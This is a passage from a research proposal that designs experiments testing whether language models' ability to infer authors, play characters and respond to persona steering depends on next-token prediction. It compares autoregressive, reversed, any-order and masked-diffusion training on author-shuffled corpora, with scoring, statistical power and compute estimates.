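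Any-order training and masked diffusion have the same loss in theory, so a difference between the two models should come mainly from attention. The any-order model also learns more from each pass over a text, because it predicts nearly every token while the diffusion model predicts about half.

A right-to-left model writes a letter from the end back to the greeting. It is still autoregressive, but it predicts the previous token instead of the next one. If personas depend on a rule that carries a scene forward in time, as janus's account suggests, this model should be bad at simulating them.

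Right-to-left models are nearly as good at prediction as left-to-right ones. In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) trained the same network of about 405 million parameters in each direction on web text. In English, the loss per token was 2.88 from left to right and 2.902 from right to left, a difference of 0.76%. In French the difference was 2.65%. The gap grew as the input lengthened from 16 to 512 tokens, so it seems to involve links between distant words. Clues to who is writing can also be far apart, but if a right-to-left model were much worse at simulating personas, a gap this small couldn't easily explain it.

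Other work supports this. *Mission* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text had perplexities much closer to normal than did models trained on sentences with shuffled words. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) argues that the autoregressive loss has no built-in direction.

Researchers could do the any-order training with the causal network that Xue and colleagues built. That team measured only perplexity and generation speed, so we don't know how well the network infers authors or plays characters. *Auto-Regressive Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) describes another causal design that can learn from both left-to-right and shuffled orders.

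Researchers could also vary the number of token orders a model trains on. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* reports results for autoregressive models with 278 million parameters, each trained on 1 to 16 orders of the same text. Their loss on new text fell as the number of orders rose, and with 16 orders it approached that of diffusion models. If a persona score changed steadily over the same range, that would be stronger evidence that order was the cause than a single comparison would be.

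Bidirectional attention on its own may matter little for continuing a text. In *On the Role of Bidirectionality in Language Model Pre-Training* (2022), models predicted the last fifth of a document from the rest. For a model with 125 million parameters, allowing bidirectional attention over the given part lowered perplexity only from 20.29 to 20.16, though the test didn't involve personas.

All the models should start from random weights, because earlier training can leave lasting effects. In *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, Touchent and de la Clergerie (2026) took fully trained masked models, trained them on medical text with next-token prediction, and then returned them to masked training. The next-token period changed the first eight layers more than nine times as much as random variation between runs would explain, and the changes persisted even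 when the masked training that followed lasted just as long. *Reverse Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) compared training on forward and reversed text, and the starting weights mattered there too. The two losses converged when models trained from scratch, but the reversed loss stayed higher when training continued from an existing model.

### Passages shuffled across authors

The data half of the experiment needs text with author labels. Researchers could cut it into 200-token passages and join ten to make each training text. In the ordinary version, all ten come from one author, in their original order. In the shuffled version, each passage comes from an author chosen at random. Both versions contain the same passages, but in the shuffled one a passage carries no information about who wrote the next.

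In the earlier two-author example, inferring the author from the spelling in one passage helps a model predict the spelling in the next. Shuffling removes this benefit, because the chance of a British spelling in the next passage stays at 50%.

Shuffling passages between authors at random would also mix up topics. A gardener writes mostly about gardening, so a model trained on the shuffled text might do badly simply because it never learned to follow a topic for long. Researchers could avoid this by swapping passages only between authors who write about the same topic, such as members of one gardening forum.

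Cutting up the documents is necessary because ordinary pretraining already mixes authors. According to *In-context Pretraining* (2023), the standard method fills each input with randomly shuffled documents, so a model learns about writers mainly from clues within a single document. The study also shows that researchers can change which documents appear together without changing the data or the number of training steps.

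Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, made a similar change to artificial data. Four invented agents wrote arithmetic equations using operators that each had a true and a false meaning. In one version, two agents were truthful with nearly every operator and the other two with almost none. In the other version, each agent was truthful with a different set of operators, so there was no generally truthful type. The researchers trained small next-token models on each version. A probe predicted whether a model's next answer would be truthful better when the data contained truthful and untruthful types than when it didn't. This supports the view that the structure of the data matters, but all the models learned by next-token prediction.

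The closest precedent with human text is *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues, 2026). It builds on *Human Language Modeling* (2022), which treats the author as the common source of a set of documents. Soni and colleagues continued training Llama 3.1 8B on 889 million tokens by 117,656 authors, from blogs, Reddit, Twitter, books, product reviews and StackExchange. One version received up to 8,192 tokens by a single author at a time, while a control received the same documents separately, with at most 200 tokens each.

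The control is a good idea, but the two versions differ in input length as well as in whether one person wrote the input. A cleaner comparison would use inputs of equal length. It would also train the models from scratch, because the original Llama could already make good use of an author's other texts. Its activations predicted bloggers' ages with a correlation of 0.853, compared with 0.858 for the version trained on one author at a time.

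A shuffled corpus still contains traces of each author, because even 200 tokens contain hints of age, mood and education. Training on it can therefore only test whether long stretches by one writer matter. A model trained this way would also correctly learn to ignore earlier passages when inferring who wrote the current one. It could then fail a test that puts the clues in one passage and the answer in another, despite being able to infer authors. Each test should therefore have two versions, one with the clues and the answer in separate passages and one with both in the same passage.

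### One measure for each behaviour

A free conversation would be an unfair test because the four methods generate text so differently, and a judge of role-play might mostly be judging the sampling settings. Those settings alone can change results greatly. When Xue and colleagues used GPT-2 Large to score text from their any-order model, the text's perplexity was 136.4 with unrestricted sampling and 4.6 with settings that favour likely tokens. A masked diffusion model of similar size scored better with unrestricted sampling (81.6) but slightly worse with the restricted settings (5.1).

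Each test should instead offer a fixed set of one-word answers and compare their probabilities. All four models can estimate the same quantity,

P(answer | all the other words in the text)

To answer each item, the diffusion model fills a single blank, and the any-order model receives all the other words first and predicts the answer last. The left-to-right and right-to-left models are scored by comparing the probabilities of the whole text with each answer in place, as was done with GPT-2 in the personality questionnaire. That calculation combines many predictions, which creates more chances for error, unless the answer is the last word the model predicts. Half of the items should put the answer at the end of the text and half at the beginning, so that each of these two models predicts the answer last equally often.

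*Beyond Human-Like Processing* (Luo, Ramscar and Love, 2024) used this kind of scoring to compare models trained on neuroscience papers with models trained on the same papers backwards. Each of 200 questions paired a real abstract with a copy whose result had been changed, and the model's choice was the abstract to which it assigned the higher probability. The backward models had higher perplexities but were slightly more accurate, though the difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. With only three pairs of models, the study could easily have missed a real difference. Luo and colleagues also reversed the text letter by letter and built a new token vocabulary for it, which they suspect helped the backward models. Reversing the order of the tokens and keeping the same vocabulary would avoid that problem.

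For author inference, the model would choose between two words that writers use differently, such as "though" and "although", in a passage by a known author. The score would be

(log-odds of the author's own word after another passage by the same author) − (log-odds of that word after a passage by someone else on the same subject)

where the log-odds are log [P(own word) / P(other word)]. A model that ignores the writer scores 0 on average. In the two-author example, a perfect predictor goes from 18% to 82% for the author's usual spelling, which is a score of about 3.0. Neither earlier passage should contain the words under test, or the model could simply copy them. This measures whether the model uses information about the writer, which probes on their own can't show.

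To test role-play, the model could read a description and answer Caron and Srivastava's questionnaire. Researchers could score each answer by averaging the points for all the adverbs, weighted by their probabilities, instead of counting only the most probable adverb. In the earlier example with invented numbers, this weighted score is 3.18. It would rise to 3.88 if a context raised the probability of "often" to 90%, and fall only to 2.94 if "never" overtook "often" by a few percentage points.

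The descriptions shouldn't contain any of the five adverbs, since a model could repeat them. They should also go against stereotypes. *Activation Oracles* (2025) does this for 100 invented people by keeping their names and shuffling everything else between them, so that Ahmed Hassan, an Egyptian who likes koshari, might become an Italian who likes jollof rice. Shuffling personality traits in the same way would prevent a model from scoring well just by guessing from a name or a job.

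Persona steering adds a direction representing a trait to a model's activations. Researchers usually derive that direction from the model's own replies, but here they should derive it from the same human-written passages for every model, such as hostile and friendly comments on the same subjects. They would then add the direction and measure how much the probabilities of hostile and friendly answers shift on other subjects, using a random direction of the same size as a control. Because a change of the same size may affect different networks differently, they should scale the direction for each model so that adding it worsens the model's ordinary predictions by a fixed amount, such as 1%.

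### Equal compute and equal predictive quality

The obvious way to compare training methods is to give each the same amount of computing. That could badly mislead, because diffusion models learn more slowly at first and then overtake autoregressive ones if both train on the same text many times. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* reports these losses for models trained on 100 million different tokens:

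| Training | Autoregressive | Masked diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| One pass, at the recommended model size | 7.07 | 10.65 |
| Best result over many passes | 3.71 (50 passes) | 3.55 (500 passes) |

After one pass, the diffusion model's loss was close to 10.82, which is what guessing evenly among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary would give, so it had learned almost nothing. If it failed a persona test at that point, we'd learn nothing about diffusion. After 500 passes it predicted new text better than the best autoregressive model did, so an advantage on the persona test might just reflect better prediction.

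According to the paper, diffusion models may need up to 16 times as much computing as next-token models to reach the same loss on fresh text. When the text is repeated, the amount of computing at which they catch up grows roughly as the 2.174th power of the amount of unique text, so doubling the text raises it by a factor of about 4.5. A corpus with author labels is likely to be small, so models would have to train on it many times, and either method could lead depending on when the researchers stopped training.

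The same can happen with ordinary masked models. In *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025) trained models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters on identical sequences of text. On sentence classification and question answering, the next-token models led for roughly the first 10,000 of 42,000 steps. The masked models then caught up and often passed them. On labelling individual words, such as names, the next-token models stayed level or ahead to the end.

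Researchers should compare the models at equal predictive quality. Their losses aren't quite comparable, because a diffusion loss gives only an upper bound on a text's negative log probability. It would be fairer to use neutral questions in the same format as the persona tests, such as whether "is" or "are" belongs in "The keys ___ on the table". The researchers would save each model at many points in training and plot its persona score against its neutral score. If the points for all four methods fall on one curve, persona simulation improves along with prediction. If the diffusion model's points lie well below the others at every neutral score, its deficit is specific to personas.

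Models matched this way can still differ in other ways. The best models trained on 100 million tokens had similar losses, but the diffusion model led 68.7% to 58.1% on a science test and was no better on everyday physical reasoning. The neutral questions should therefore cover several skills. Matching can also hide an effect. If diffusion produces worse personas only because it makes prediction harder to learn, the difference will disappear at equal quality and appear only at equal compute, so researchers should report both comparisons.

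### How many contexts and how many models

A persona test also has to be large enough to detect a difference between the new models. Caron and Srivastava found correlations between context and score of 0.40 for BERT and 0.54 for GPT-2. If the true correlations for two of the new models are the same as these, the test should have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

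Fisher's z-transformation turns a correlation r into a number whose random error hardly depends on r:

z = ½ · ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

It gives 0.424 for 0.40 and 0.604 for 0.54, so the difference is 0.1805. If each model has its own n independent contexts, the standard error of the difference is √(2 / (n − 3)). The required number is

n = 3 + 2 · ((1.96 + 0.84) / 0.1805)² ≈ 485 contexts per model

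Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 50 independent contexts per model, that chance would be about 14%, and with 250 it would be about 52%. Caron and Srivastava had 250 contexts in all, but these weren't independent, because each statement appeared with five adverbs.

Giving both models the same contexts can reduce the number of contexts needed, because some are hard for every model and that shared difficulty partly cancels out in the comparison. If the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.7, the standard correction for correlations that share a variable reduces the number to about 180. Showing that two models are *equally* good takes more contexts. If each model is given separate contexts, ruling out a difference as large as 0.1805 in either direction takes about 530 per model, even if the true difference is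 zero.

The experiment should train each of the eight kinds of model several times, because another run of the same training might give a different result. Testing more contexts would make the comparison of two particular networks more precise, but it wouldn't show how much the result varies between runs. Touchent and de la Clergerie compared two masked models trained on the same data in the same order, with only their random seeds differing. The models' activations differed by 49.7%, on a scale where 0% means identical structure and 100% means no linear relationship.

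Three runs of each would make 24 models. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used about 81,000 GPU-hours to train 15 models on 100 billion tokens each, or 5,400 hours per model on average. At that rate, the 24 models would take about 130,000 hours, compared with 110,000 for their whole study. A pilot with smaller models would take far less compute, but it would be more likely that none of the models simulates personas well enough to compare.

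### What each outcome would show

This table applies to each of the three behaviours separately, because their results could differ. "Succeeds" means a model scores clearly above its controls. The first four rows assume that the models predict equally well, and the first six concern ordinary text.

| Outcome | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| All four methods succeed equally well | Next-token prediction isn't necessary |
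| Only the left-to-right model succeeds | Predicting forwards matters |
| Only the left-to-right and right-to-left models succeed | A fixed order matters more than its direction |
| Every model except masked diffusion succeeds | Bidirectional attention is the obstacle |
| Masked diffusion lags at equal compute but not at equal quality | Diffusion learns to predict text more slowly, and personas with it |
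| No model succeeds, even from left to right | The models or the corpus are too small to decide anything |
| Shuffling authors lowers every method's score by a similar amount | Long stretches by one writer matter, whatever the objective |
| Shuffling lowers some methods' scores much more than others' | The effect of the data depends on the objective |
| Shuffling changes nothing | Clues within a passage are enough, or the tests measure something other than the writer |

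A positive result would be easier to interpret than a negative one. If even one good masked diffusion model infers authors, plays characters and responds to steering, training only to predict the next token can't be necessary for these abilities. If the model fails, it may just be weak. That is less likely if it scores as well as a left-to-right model on neutral questions, but personas may still appear only in larger models or after more training. A failure would be convincing only if diffusion models kept failing as they grew while left-to-right models kept succeeding.

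Masked diffusion includes left-to-right prediction as one of its many orders, and this small share might be enough to produce persona simulation. The right-to-left model would help test this, because it never predicts a word from the words before it. If both it and the diffusion model simulated personas, neither left-to-right prediction nor a fixed order could be essential.

Success under all four methods wouldn't show that human text is enough on its own, because all four train models to predict words that people wrote. Testing that claim would require a model that learns from the same text without predicting any of it. One candidate is the kind of text GAN that janus discusses.
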